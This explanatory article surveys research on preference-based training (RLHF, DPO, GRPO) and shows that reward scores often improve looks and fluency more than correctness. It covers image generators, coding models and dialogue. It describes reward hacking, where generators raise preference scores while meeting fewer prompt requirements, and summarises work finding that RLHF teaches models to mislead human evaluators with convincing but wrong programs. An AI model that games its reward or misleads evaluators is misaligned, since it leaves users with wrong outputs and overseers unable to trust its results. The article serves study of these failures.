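# Why preference rewards improve polish faster than correctness in images, code and dialogue

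## What is a preference reward, and how can polish and correctness be measured separately?

Suppose a person asks an image generator for five cats on a sofa and gets two pictures. One is attractive, with late sunlight on the fur, but shows only four cats. The other is flat and slightly blurred but shows five. The person clicks on the one they like better. If they choose the four-cat picture, the click is recorded as a win for it in a dataset that developers may use to train the next version of the generator.

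This kind of training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers of image generators, coding assistants and chatbots use it because much of what people want from a model is hard to write down as a formula. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) illustrates this with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. A reader may prefer one poem, but neither is the right answer, whereas the question of who is president of the United States has one. Similarly, the number of cats in an image has a right answer while the lighting is a matter of taste, but a rater judges both with a single click.

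Polish here means the qualities a rater can judge at a glance: beauty, fluency, formatting, length and a confident tone. Correctness means whether an output does what the user asked or is factually accurate, as determined by a check that does not depend on the output's appeal. For images, correctness is usually called faithfulness, the share of the prompt's requirements that the picture satisfies.

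### From clicks to a trained model

The process starts with comparisons. For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web app in which users typed a prompt, saw two images and chose the one they preferred or declared a tie. The app then replaced the losing image with a new one and the user chose again. Their experiments used a version of the dataset with 583,747 training examples from 4,375 users.

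Other teams gave their raters more guidance. In *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), trained annotators rated each image for its match to the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness, then ranked four to nine images per prompt, which yielded 136,892 compared pairs. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025), the third version of the Human Preference Score (HPS), assembled 1.17 million comparisons. Some came from choices already made by users of the Midjourney image service. For the rest, 9 to 19 annotators viewed each pair, and each made a single choice based on aesthetics, similarity to the prompt and overall coherence.

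However detailed the instructions to raters are, the result is a ranking of answers. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often incorrect. It only had to be better than the alternative shown.

Next, developers fit a reward model, a network that takes the prompt and one output and returns a single number, r. The standard way to connect that number to the clicks is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

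P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Fitting adjusts the network to minimize the average of −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all the pairs. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 10 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. A reward of 7 therefore has no meaning on its own, and it doesn't show that the output met seven out of ten requirements.

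The four-cat picture therefore gets a single score for both its lighting and the number of cats. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* that two images made for the same prompt often differ in style, artifacts and content at once. A reward model can then predict the preferred image in many pairs from style alone.

The last stage is to train the generator itself, which in this setting goes by the name policy. The policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable. A second term holds it back:

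maximise: expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from the starting model. It is the average, over the policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how much more probable each output is under the policy than under the starting model. Multiplying it by β gives the KL penalty, so a larger β penalizes drift more heavily. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates people's judgments and was trained only on the sort of outputs they compared. A policy that drifts far enough may produce outputs that score well for bad reasons. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the training reward without improving, or while harming, what its designers wanted to measure.

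Lambert derives the exact solution to this objective. The ideal policy multiplies each output's old probability by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If β = 0.5 and the sunlit four-cat picture scores 1 point above the dull five-cat one, the odds of the four-cat picture against the five-cat picture grow by a factor of e², about 7.4. If the two were equally likely at the start, the policy now picks the four-cat picture, which has the wrong count, over the five-cat one about 88% of the time.

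Developers also use preference signals without training the generator. In best-of-n selection, the generator produces n outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The exact solution gives the ideal policy for a given reward, and DPO rearranges it to express the reward in terms of the policy. The reward equals β times the logarithm of the factor by which an output's probability has grown, plus a term that cancels when two outputs for the same prompt are compared. Putting this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a training objective that widens the gap between the winner's gain in probability and the loser's.

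Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) draws a group of outputs for one prompt and scores each against the others:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Four images with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 get advantages of roughly −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3, and training makes the above-average images more probable. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to flow-matching models, a common type of image generator that turns noise into a picture in small steps. The same formula works whether the reward comes from human preferences, from a check with a definite answer (a verifiable reward), or from the combined answers to many small questions about one output (a decomposed reward).

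### Two sets of measurements

| | Polish | Usual measure | Correctness | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | beauty, light, realism | preference scores, aesthetic predictors | the right objects, counts, colours, positions and lettering | object detection, text recognition |
| Code | tidy layout, comments, a confident explanation | votes between two programs | the program does what the task specifies | unit tests |
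| Dialogue | fluency, formatting, length, tone | votes between two answers | the claims are true and answer the question | known answers, fact checks |

Researchers usually report votes as a win rate, the share of side-by-side comparisons in which people prefer one model's output to another's.

For images, the closest measure of polish alone is the aesthetic predictor from LAION, an organisation that publishes open image datasets. As *ReNO* (2024) explains, this predictor takes only the image, not the prompt, so it cannot penalise an image for omitting something the prompt asked for. PickScore, the reward model that Kirstain and colleagues fitted to their users' clicks, takes both. On held-out pairs, it matched the user's choice 70.5% of the time, compared with 68.0% for human experts (friends and colleagues of the researchers) and 56.8% for both an aesthetic predictor and random guessing.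 The scoring rule gives half a point for some ties.

That last figure could mean that the people who wrote the prompts cared about something that a score of the image alone leaves out, or that the predictor measured beauty poorly. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Still, Kirstain and colleagues compared PickScore with CLIP, a general-purpose network that measures how well an image matches a text, and found that PickScore often favoured the more attractive image, even though that image was sometimes less faithful to the prompt. PickScore, HPS and ImageReward all mix attractiveness with faithfulness, so a rise in any of them may come from more attractive pictures, more faithful ones or both. Showing which has improved requires a measure that attractiveness does not affect.

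*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) tests whether an image matches its prompt. It uses 553 prompts built from templates, in six groups: one object, two objects, counting, colours, relative position, and "attribute binding", where two objects must each have their own colour. An object detector finds the objects in the image, simple rules count them and compare their positions, and a classifier names their colours. The image passes only if every element of the prompt is right. The verdicts agreed with human annotators 83% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. The detector has trouble with clip art and with overlapping objects of the same type. The counting prompts also stop at four, so the test does not cover a prompt for five cats.

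GenEval is becoming outdated. *RAISE* (2026) reports an overall score of 0.94 for a method that refines images without extra training. *EPIC* (2026) reaches 90.0% but treats the result as secondary, arguing that the benchmark is largely saturated and its evaluator is no longer well matched to newer images. In an audit for that paper, the language model GPT-5.5 accepted some images that the original evaluator had failed, with disagreements over counting, colour and position. A three-point gap between two high-scoring generators may therefore come from evaluator errors, though a thirty-point gap is still meaningful.

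For lettering, the usual measure compares the words in the image with the words requested in the prompt. Liu and colleagues compute 1 − (edit distance / length of the requested text), with a minimum of zero, where the edit distance is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one string into the other. A sign that reads BAKERRY instead of BAKERY scores 0.83. They also give partial credit for counting, so an image with four of the five requested cats would get a training reward of 0.8. GenEval's pass-or-fail rule would give the same image zero. Researchers have to decide whether to give partial credit, and two studies of the same generator can report different scores for that reason alone.

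Code and dialogue have their own checks for correctness. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used both. Its programming problems came from APPS, a collection with an average of 34 unit tests per problem. Each test runs the program on some input and compares the result with the right one. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, though no set of tests covers every input. The reading questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of passages about 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The right answer was the one three to five people settled on with no time limit. This measure also rests on human judgment, but it is independent of appeal because those people answered the question about the passage without seeing a model's argument.

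Votes in dialogue often come from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public site where users compare answers from two anonymous models. Not everything those votes reward is decoration. In an appendix on the complaint that RLHF is "just style", Lambert argues that style is bound up with the information itself. An explanation that a beginner cannot follow does not fully answer the beginner's question. Similarly, when a user asks for a *cosy* picture of five cats, cosiness is one of the requirements.

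People also disagree about correctness, as the 88% agreement among GenEval's annotators suggests, but they disagree more about preferences. Pairs of annotators for Xu and colleagues agreed on the better image only 65.3% of the time. The two figures come from different tasks with different chance levels, so the gap between them is only a rough comparison.

### Truth, approval and the proxy for approval

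Wen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of reward. True correctness is what the developers want. Human approval is what people say when they evaluate an output, usually in a hurry. The learned proxy is the score that training increases, and it approximates human approval because asking a person about every output would cost too much.

Their programming experiment roughly measures these distances. In a pilot study, evaluators tended to judge a program by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average, so the researchers built a proxy by hand that gave full reward to any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This proxy had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one human and another. True correctness, measured by the full test suite, had a correlation of only 0.49 with the same verdicts. A better reward model would bring the proxy closer to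 human approval, but it would not bring approval closer to correctness, and it might reproduce the evaluators' mistakes more exactly.

So the claim that preference rewards improve polish "faster" than correctness can describe three different patterns:

- Both rise, but polish rises more. Lambert describes something like this for Tülu 3, an openly documented language model, where a stage of preference training gave a substantial boost on chat comparisons and also improved skills such as mathematics and coding.
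- Polish rises and correctness stays flat. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, human approval went up by 14.3 percentage points after training and correctness barely moved.
- Polish rises and correctness falls. The developers of Alibaba's early Qwen models, whom Lambert quotes, found that DPO improved their results with human raters and worsened their results on benchmarks.

The mildest of these patterns is the hardest to establish because the two measures rarely share a scale. A gain of ten points in win rate and five points on GenEval does not show that polish improved twice as fast. Wen and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting approval and correctness as percentages of the same set of outputs, which few studies do. Showing that correctness stayed flat or fell does not require a shared scale, but it does require a test on which scores can still rise. A generator that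 already scores 0.94 on GenEval will look nearly flat even if its counting keeps getting better.

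## Do image generators trained on preferences get composition, counting and text right?

In 2025 and 2026, several teams ran similar experiments in which they trained a finished image generator on only a preference reward, then checked how well its pictures matched their prompts. Some generators became less faithful to their prompts as their preference score rose, some became slightly more faithful, and a few produced pictures that looked worse to independent judges. The outcome depended on which preference score and generator the teams used, and probably on the training prompts.

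### Composition

In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-Medium), an open-weight image generator. They trained it on 10,000 prompts sampled at random from those users had typed into Arena's image-comparison site, generating 24 images for each prompt. One run used HPSv3 as its only reward. After 1,000 steps, the model's HPSv3 score on 1,000 held-out prompts had risen by 33%, but faithfulness had fallen by about 14%.

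The faithfulness score comes from a checklist. A language model splits each prompt into yes/no questions, about 18 on average, such as "Is there a cat?" and "Is the cat red?". A second model, the judge, answers them from the picture. If there is no cat, every question about the cat counts as failed. The score is the share of questions answered yes. On 1,810 questions that a person had also answered, the answers of the judge model chosen for training matched the person's 91.9% of the time.

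The 33% rise in reward score and the 14% fall in faithfulness can't be compared directly. Faithfulness is the share of requirements met, so the generator met about one-seventh fewer requirements than before. The 33% rise can't be interpreted this way, because only differences between reward scores are meaningful, not their ratios.

The pictures did not clearly get better looking either. Gemini 3 Flash, which had no part in the training, compared pictures from the original and HPSv3-trained generators on the same 1,000 prompts, judging faithfulness, lettering and visual quality together. It chose the HPSv3-trained generator only 32.9% of the time. So this run is better described as reward hacking than as polish improving faster than correctness.

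On FLUX.1-dev, a stronger open-weight generator, training on PickScore alone for 1,250 steps lowered faithfulness by 1.1%. Training on the checklist alone for the same number of steps raised it by 6.8%, so the generator had room to improve.

Ban, Xie and colleagues also tested their trained generators on 310 much harder prompts, which average about 430 words and 31 requirements, and on DPG-Bench, an older set of 1,065 prompts of about 70 words each. The figures are the shares of requirements that the images met.

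| Generator | Training reward | Hard prompts | DPG-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-Medium | none | 0.328 | 0.894 |
| | PickScore | 0.353 | 0.894 |
| | ImageReward | 0.331 | 0.894 |
| | mix of four preference scores | 0.322 | 0.887 |
| | HPSv3 | 0.281 | 0.875 |
| FLUX.1-dev | none | 0.446 | 0.902 |
| | HPSv3 | 0.468 | 0.909 |
| | PickScore | 0.463 | 0.919 |
| | mix of four preference scores | 0.461 | 0.906 |
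| | ImageReward | 0.425 | 0.910 |

Five of the eight preference-trained models did better on the hard prompts than they had before that training. This is the best evidence that preference training doesn't always reduce faithfulness, though the changes are small. PickScore's gain on SD3.5-Medium is less than one extra requirement met per picture, and HPSv3's loss is about one and a half. On FLUX.1-dev, PickScore's effect goes from a 1.1% fall on ordinary prompts to a 4% rise on hard ones. The two measurements may come from different points in training, but it seems safest to read them together as no change.

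HPSv3 hurt SD3.5-Medium and slightly helped FLUX.1-dev. A weak KL penalty can't explain this difference on its own, because the SD3.5-Medium runs had a small penalty and the FLUX.1-dev runs had none.

Contrary to the usual pattern, training SD3.5-Medium on ImageReward made its pictures less appealing, though they met as many requirements as before. Gemini 3 Flash preferred the original generator's pictures about two times in three. Human voters seem to agree. They compared several of these models with a generator trained on both PickScore and the checklist, which beat the original SD3.5-Medium in 55.9% of votes and the ImageReward-trained version in 95.5%.

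The largest loss of composition comes from a different PickScore run on the same generator. *Flow-OPD* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the version of SD3.5-Medium that the Flow-GRPO team had trained on PickScore alone. That training had raised its PickScore from 21.64 to 23.19 but lowered its GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.51. The other run produced a slight gain in composition, even though it used the same preference score and the same family of training algorithm.

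The training prompts may partly explain this. Fang and colleagues trained another version of SD3.5-Medium on a blend of PickScore and DeQA, a predictor of image quality, using prompts from three sets, including those written for GenEval-style composition and for lettering. That model reached almost the same PickScore, 23.02, with a GenEval score of 0.64, slightly above the untrained generator's. A model can therefore reach a high PickScore without getting worse at composition. PickScore takes the prompt as input, so it may give some credit for the right objects when the prompts are mostly about objects. The Arena prompts in the run that gained were also full of specific requirements. But the blended run changed both the reward and the prompts, so we can't tell which change protected composition.

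Detailed prompts were not enough for FLUX.2-dev, a newer generator with 32 billion parameters. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) used a different algorithm to train it on 10,000 filtered Arena prompts in two preference-only runs. One run used PickScore, and the other used a new reward model they had fitted to about 5 million Arena votes on images from more than 100 generators. Every 30 steps up to step 150, they had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare each run's images with the original generator's on 1,000 prompts.

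In both runs, the trained model won fewer than half of the comparisons on faithfulness, and its share kept falling during training. In the run on Arena votes, its share on visual quality stayed at or above half. This is nearly direct evidence of a trade-off between visual quality and faithfulness, because the same judge rated both on the same pairs of images. It also suggests that the problem isn't only a shortage of votes, since the reward model in the Arena run had learned from roughly ten times as many comparisons as PickScore.

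The overall results were less clear. At its best checkpoint, the model trained on Arena votes won 50.7% of comparisons with the original, and the PickScore model won 46.1%. When GPT-5.4 judged the same checkpoints, the Arena model won 41.7% and the PickScore model 51.7%. On 791 generally simpler prompts from another benchmark, the preference-only model won 52.7% of comparisons with the original. In individual pictures, Ban, Hsu and colleagues saw the model trained on Arena votes drift towards generic embellishment and sometimes leave out things the prompt had asked for.

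### One study, two sizes of generator

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, followed many measures at once while training Janus-Pro, an open model that generates a picture piece by piece, much as a chatbot generates words. They trained separate copies on four rewards:

- HPS, in its second version, as the preference reward.
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are in the picture.
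- ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt.
- HPS and the detector together.

Training ran for about 3,000 steps, but the researchers plot the HPS run only to step 1,200 because its scores began to collapse soon afterwards. Up to that point, its HPS and aesthetic scores rose while its composition and prompt-matching scores clearly fell. In the detector and ORM runs, the score used for training rose while the aesthetic and preference scores fell. Training on HPS and the detector together gave steadier, more moderate gains.

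PickScore did not rise consistently in any of the runs, even the one trained on HPS. If HPS training had made the pictures more likeable in general, PickScore should have risen somewhat too, so part of the rise in HPS was probably specific to that metric.

The final models score higher on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require world knowledge. For example, the prompt "Traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival" should produce mooncakes. GPT-4o grades each picture on realism, aesthetic quality and consistency with what the prompt implies. Janus-Pro has a 1-billion-parameter version and a 7-billion-parameter version.

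| Training reward | 1B: aesthetic | 1B: consistency | 7B: aesthetic | 7B: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.379 | 0.242 | 0.553 | 0.434 |
| HPS | 0.612 | 0.296 | 0.653 | 0.416 |
| detector | 0.440 | 0.291 | 0.544 | 0.445 |
| HPS and detector | 0.596 | 0.319 | 0.676 | 0.478 |

On the small model, HPS raised the aesthetic score by 0.233 and consistency by 0.054. The detector reward, which is meant to get the right objects into the picture, raised consistency no more than HPS did. So small consistency gains on WISE are not unique to preference rewards.

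On the large model, HPS raised the aesthetic score by 0.1 but lowered consistency by 0.018 and realism from 0.547 to 0.475. One plausible reason for the difference is that the small model's pictures were so poor that almost any clean-up made their subjects easier to recognise, whereas the large model's subjects were already recognisable. This pattern may not hold generally, because in the FLUX.1-dev results the stronger generator did better with HPSv3 than the weaker one.

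The prompts may also help explain the detector's weak results on WISE. A detector that looks for named objects can't train a generator to add mooncakes when the prompt mentions only the festival. On a second benchmark, LMM4LMM, which scores how well a picture matches its text, the detector did better than HPS. It raised the small model's score from 0.506 to 0.537, while HPS raised it only to 0.507. The detector raised the large model's score from 0.542 to 0.557, while HPS lowered it to 0.521.

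Hong and colleagues found broken structure under every reward they tried, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. To test whether reward models penalize such faults, they collected 202 pairs of pictures. Each pair was made for one prompt and had one clean picture and one containing an artifact. HPS scored the clean picture higher in 53% of pairs, which is close to chance. The aesthetic predictor did so in only 42%, so it usually scored the broken picture higher. ImageReward did best of the existing preference scores, at 68%. The detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 of the 202 pairs, because it still counts a bent racket as a racket.

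The proposed remedy, ArtifactReward, is the probability that a vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. The wording of the question was refined automatically using about 200 labelled images. ArtifactReward chose the clean picture in 80% of pairs, though it was built to make this distinction.

Adding ArtifactReward to HPS training removed the extra limbs, which raised the large model's realism score on WISE from 0.475 to 0.661. Its aesthetic score fell from 0.653 to 0.582, partly because the pictures were less saturated. Consistency, which measures how well the pictures match the prompt, rose only from 0.416 to 0.426, still below the untrained model's 0.434.

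### Counting

Direct evidence about counting is scarce. GenEval includes a counting group, but Fang and colleagues report only the overall score, so the 12-point drop after PickScore training could have come from counting, colours or several groups at once. The groups also start at very different levels. *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization* (2025) lists the untrained SD3.5-Medium at 0.98 for single objects, 0.81 for colours, 0.50 for counting and 0.24 for relative position. The same paper reports aesthetic and preference scores for two PickScore-trained versions of SD3.5-Medium, but no GenEval or text-accuracy scores for them.

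The only separate counting score comes from *CAST*, a paper on checklist rewards, in which the preference-trained baseline lowered FLUX.2-dev's score from 66.2 to 64.2. Together with the duplicated objects in the Janus-Pro pictures, this suggests that preference training doesn't fix counting, but a two-point drop is too small to be good evidence that it makes counting much worse.

### Lettering and style

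Fang and colleagues found that text accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.69 in the same PickScore run that made composition so much worse, although the reward did not check spelling. The blend of PickScore and DeQA raised it to 0.66. Mangled letters are ugly as well as wrong, so people choosing between two pictures may often have rejected the one that had them, and PickScore could have learned to score such pictures lower. This is the clearest case in which preference training improved a form of correctness that a program can check, but the same generator reached 0.92 when its reward was text accuracy itself.

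That test uses prompts that ask for words, but the lettering problem on FLUX.2-dev included words that nobody had requested. Ban, Hsu and colleagues examined 205 failures of one of their trained models and found two recurring faults. The model added garbled or unrequested text, such as nonsense on a napkin, and it drifted towards photorealism when the prompt had named a different style. When asked for a picture in the manner of the storybook illustrator Elsa Beskow, it produced something that looked like a photograph, although the original generator had got the style right. Voters may well prefer a photographic finish on average, but this prompt required a different style.

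The 205 failures came from a model whose reward combined Arena votes with a faithfulness checklist and, for strict prompts, a second checklist against unrequested additions. The audit therefore shows which faults remained despite the checklists, but it doesn't measure how common they are under a preference reward alone.

A follow-up run offers some evidence that the preference part of the reward was to blame. The researchers trained another model, this time withholding any positive preference reward from pictures with one of these faults. Clean lettering accounted for 9% of that model's wins over the original generator, up from 3%. The overall win rate hardly moved, at 63.5% compared with 64.2% before, so the change fixed some failures and introduced or left others.

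Preference-only training did worst on Ideogram 4, a generator known for its lettering and, at the time, the highest-ranked open model on Arena's image leaderboard. The version trained on Arena votes won only 26.6% of comparisons with the original, and the PickScore version won 33.4%. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, they won 28.5% and 40.3%. These runs weren't strictly preference-only, because Ban, Hsu and colleagues added a text-accuracy reward to every run in this comparison after finding that further training could badly damage Ideogram 4's lettering.

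The two models still lost by a wide margin, which shows that a preference reward built from millions of votes can make a strong generator worse even in an overall comparison. The losses don't show that correctness in particular fell behind, because the judges' overall verdict covers both looks and faithfulness and there is no breakdown for these runs.

### Do voters ignore faithfulness?

If people ignored the prompt when voting, a preference reward would carry no information about whether an image matches it. Ban, Xie and colleagues make a weaker claim, that public rankings are a poor guide to faithfulness. They ran 11 closed commercial systems on their 310 hard prompts and compared the results with each system's place on the public Arena leaderboard. The lettering column covers the 21 prompts for which more than 30% of the questions were about text.

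| System | Requirements met | Lettering prompts | Place in public votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 0.855 | 0.906 | 3 |
| Grok Imagine | 0.849 | 0.881 | 8 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 0.796 | 0.744 | 4 |
| Recraft V4 | 0.787 | 0.817 | 29 |
| Wan 2.6 | 0.768 | 0.800 | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 0.768 | 0.750 | 14 |
| GPT Image 1 | 0.722 | 0.726 | 27 |
| Imagen 4 Ultra | 0.680 | 0.659 | 17 |
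| Imagen 4 | 0.659 | 0.602 | 22 |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | 0.609 | 0.471 | 15 |
| Ideogram 3 | 0.523 | 0.570 | 42 |

The systems' ranking seems fairly robust to the choice of checklist. When GPT-5.4 wrote the questions instead of Gemini 3 Pro, no system moved by more than one place. But Gemini 3 Flash answered the questions both times, so this check doesn't cover errors in its answers.

Recraft V4 is the striking exception, ranking 29th in the votes but fourth of the 11 in faithfulness. HunyuanImage 3.0 is the reverse, ranking 15th in the votes but tenth in faithfulness and last on lettering. Still, the rank correlation between votes and faithfulness, calculated from the table, is about 0.65, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The two rankings also agree on which of the 11 systems comes first and which comes last.

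Without those two systems, the correlation falls from 0.65 to about 0.35. Even the 0.65 comes from only 11 systems, so the true relation could be anything from almost none to very strong. For the lettering prompts, of which there are only 21, the correlation is about 0.45.

Ban, Xie and colleagues take the mismatches as a sign that people sometimes put an image's looks ahead of its faithfulness to the prompt. They may be right, but the table can't establish this because the votes and the checklist scores come from different prompts. The researchers chose the 310 checklist prompts for their length, and these are about four times as long as the typical Arena prompt. A voter who asked for "cat in red moccasins" has very little to check, and could care a great deal about faithfulness without finding out which system best handles 31 requirements at once.

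## Do people prefer code that works or code that looks good?

Developers now train coding models largely on tests. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes all its unit tests, as a dominant reward in this training. As a result, few coding experiments resemble those on image generators, where a human preference score was the only reward. The closest is the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, whose reward imitated evaluators' quick checks. Most of the other evidence comes from people, or models standing in for them, choosing between two programs.

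### Can a model learn correctness from comparisons?

Comparisons may be a poor way to teach correctness even when the right program always wins. In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) built pairs of programs, using tests and analysis tools instead of human voters to decide which was better. They trained six small open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on only the better program, making that program more probable, while direct preference optimization (DPO) uses both. The figures below are the percentages of 500 test problems that each model solved at least once in five attempts.

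| Model | Before training | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 1.4 | 6.2 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek 1.3B | 8.6 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 9.4 | 14.8 | 11.0 | 14.6 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 17.8 | 22.0 | 18.6 | 22.0 |
| Magicoder 6.7B | 16.0 | 22.0 | 18.2 | 20.6 |
| Qwen 7B | 20.8 | 27.0 | 25.4 | 25.8 |

DPO improved five of the six models, but SFT beat it on all six, and adding DPO after SFT never helped.

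An example from the paper suggests why. Suppose a model gives three programs probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and the training pair ranks the first above the second. Probabilities of 0.2, 0 and 0.8 would minimise the DPO loss, because the second program's probability has fallen to zero and the first's has not. But the first program, which is the correct one, has become less likely, and most of the probability is now on the third program, which was not in the comparison. SFT would instead push the first program's probability towards 1. When Yin and colleagues tracked the probabilities of the better and worse programs during DPO training, both fell.

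Results were different for efficiency, where nobody can be sure that the best known program is the fastest possible. In five of the six models, adding DPO after SFT raised the share of test-passing programs that ran more efficiently than a reference solution. But adding DPO lowered the share of problems for which a model wrote a program that was both correct and simpler than the reference, again in five of six models. Yin and colleagues suspect that DPO made fewer programs pass.

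No human rater misjudged anything here, so careless voting can't explain the weak results on correctness. But the results come from small models and a single comparison-based algorithm. A method that keeps testing the model's new programs during training might not shift probability to untested programs in the same way.

### What programmers miss when they read code

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) tested the free version of ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, on 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. They checked its answers against accepted human answers and documentation, and found errors in 52% and unnecessary material in 77%. Only 2% of the code errors were syntax errors, while 48% were wrong logic and 39% were misused or invented library functions, so the broken code usually looked like working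 code.

Twelve programmers, eleven of them students, then compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones for 20 minutes each. They could run the code, and all of them tested part of at least one answer. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. When an answer was wrong, they failed to notice 39% of the time.

The participants chose the human answer almost twice as often as ChatGPT's, and ten of the twelve named correctness as a main reason for their choices, so these figures don't show that programmers prefer polish to working code. The 77% is also less striking than it sounds, because ChatGPT had answered five of the study's eight questions (63%) wrongly. With only about 20 choices in ChatGPT's favour, the difference between 77% and 63% could easily be chance.

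The interviews suggest that participants wanted correct answers but couldn't always identify them. Seven said that ChatGPT's clear, thorough explanations had made them believe a wrong answer. Participants tended to miss errors when checking meant running the code in a development environment or reading long documentation.

The 52% error rate is out of date. By 2026, researchers were testing models on whole web applications (for example, Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026, *WebCraftBench*), a much harder task than answering a forum question. Better models make fewer mistakes, but people don't necessarily catch a larger share of them, since the remaining mistakes may be harder to see.

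*Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) measured how well developers judge code when they take their time. In each pair, one program was better according to tests, a count of processor instructions or a security analyser. Three developers from a team of 18 judged each pair by majority vote. A tie scored half a point, which hides an important difference, so the last column below excludes ties.

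| Property | Pairs | Score with ties as half | Judged equal | Right when they chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 660 | 84.9% | 19% | 93% |
| Efficiency | 352 | 74.9% | 11% | 78% |
| Security | 207 | 59.7% | 74% | 87% |

The security score is low mostly because developers saw no difference between a safe program and a vulnerable one. When they did see a difference, they were usually right. None reported low confidence in their security judgments, and 19% reported very high confidence, compared with 11% for efficiency. A reward model trained on these votes would learn little about security because most of the votes would be ties.

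These developers judged correctness well but slowly. Each judgment took 7.8 minutes on average, so the three developers together spent 23.4 minutes on each pair, at an estimated cost of $6.10. That is expensive for a dataset with hundreds of thousands of comparisons, which is one reason people use models as judges.

The way code looks may also sway model judges. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues trained two judges on code without comments, the notes programmers write to explain a program. When they tested the judges on the same correctness pairs with the comments left in, accuracy fell from 63.0% to 59.1% for one judge and from 59.5% to 53.3% for the other. Comments don't affect what a program does, but the researchers suspect that good-looking ones made faulty code more convincing to the judges.

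### What votes reward besides passing tests

A voter may reject code that passes every test for reasons other than its appearance. For example, a user might ask for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers with a loop and get one that calls itself repeatedly instead. It may pass every test, but it doesn't follow the user's instruction. Zhong and colleagues wrote 30 instructions like this, each with an automatic check, covering matters such as line length, the number of branches in a function, documentation format and which library to use. They added these instructions to two existing sets of problems, one of practical programming tasks and one of contest problems, and tested 31 models.

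They then compared the results with each model's rating on Arena's coding questions, which rests on more than 800,000 votes. They combined two scores:

combined score = α × instruction following + (1 − α) × test performance

On both sets of problems, a mixture of instruction following and test performance matched the ratings better than either score alone. For the practical tasks, the best weight on instruction following was 0.4 when the comparison used the scores themselves and 0.7 when it used only the order of the models. Instruction following alone predicted that order better than test performance did, but for contest problems test performance was the better single predictor.

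The best mixture could not have done worse than either score alone, because the researchers tried every weight from 0 to 1 and picked the best. The improvement was clear, but it comes from only 31 models, and the two best weights are far apart. The ratings also describe whole models, and a model that follows formatting instructions well may win votes for other reasons, such as understanding vague requests, so the result doesn't show that any particular voter checked the line length.

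Still, the experiment suggests that some of what voters reward beyond the tests may be correctness that no unit test covers. This could also help explain a result that Zhong and colleagues cite from Copilot Arena, where programmers choose between suggested pieces of code. The rankings there correlate weakly or even negatively with scores on popular coding tests.

When two programs both work, experts often disagree about which is nicer. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026) hired 73 experts to compare 2,944 pairs of Python programs. The programs in each pair solved the same problem but differed in their comments, division into functions, computational complexity or readability. Three experts rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer the first program) to 5 (strongly prefer the second).

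On average, two experts' ratings of the same pair differed by 1.74 points. If they had picked numbers from 0 to 5 at random, the average gap would have been 1.94. For comments the gap was 1.93, so the experts showed almost no agreement on whether more comments were better. They agreed most on readability, with a gap of 1.49. A reward model trained on everyone's votes would have little shared preference about comments to learn from, though it could still learn the preferences of whichever group voted most.

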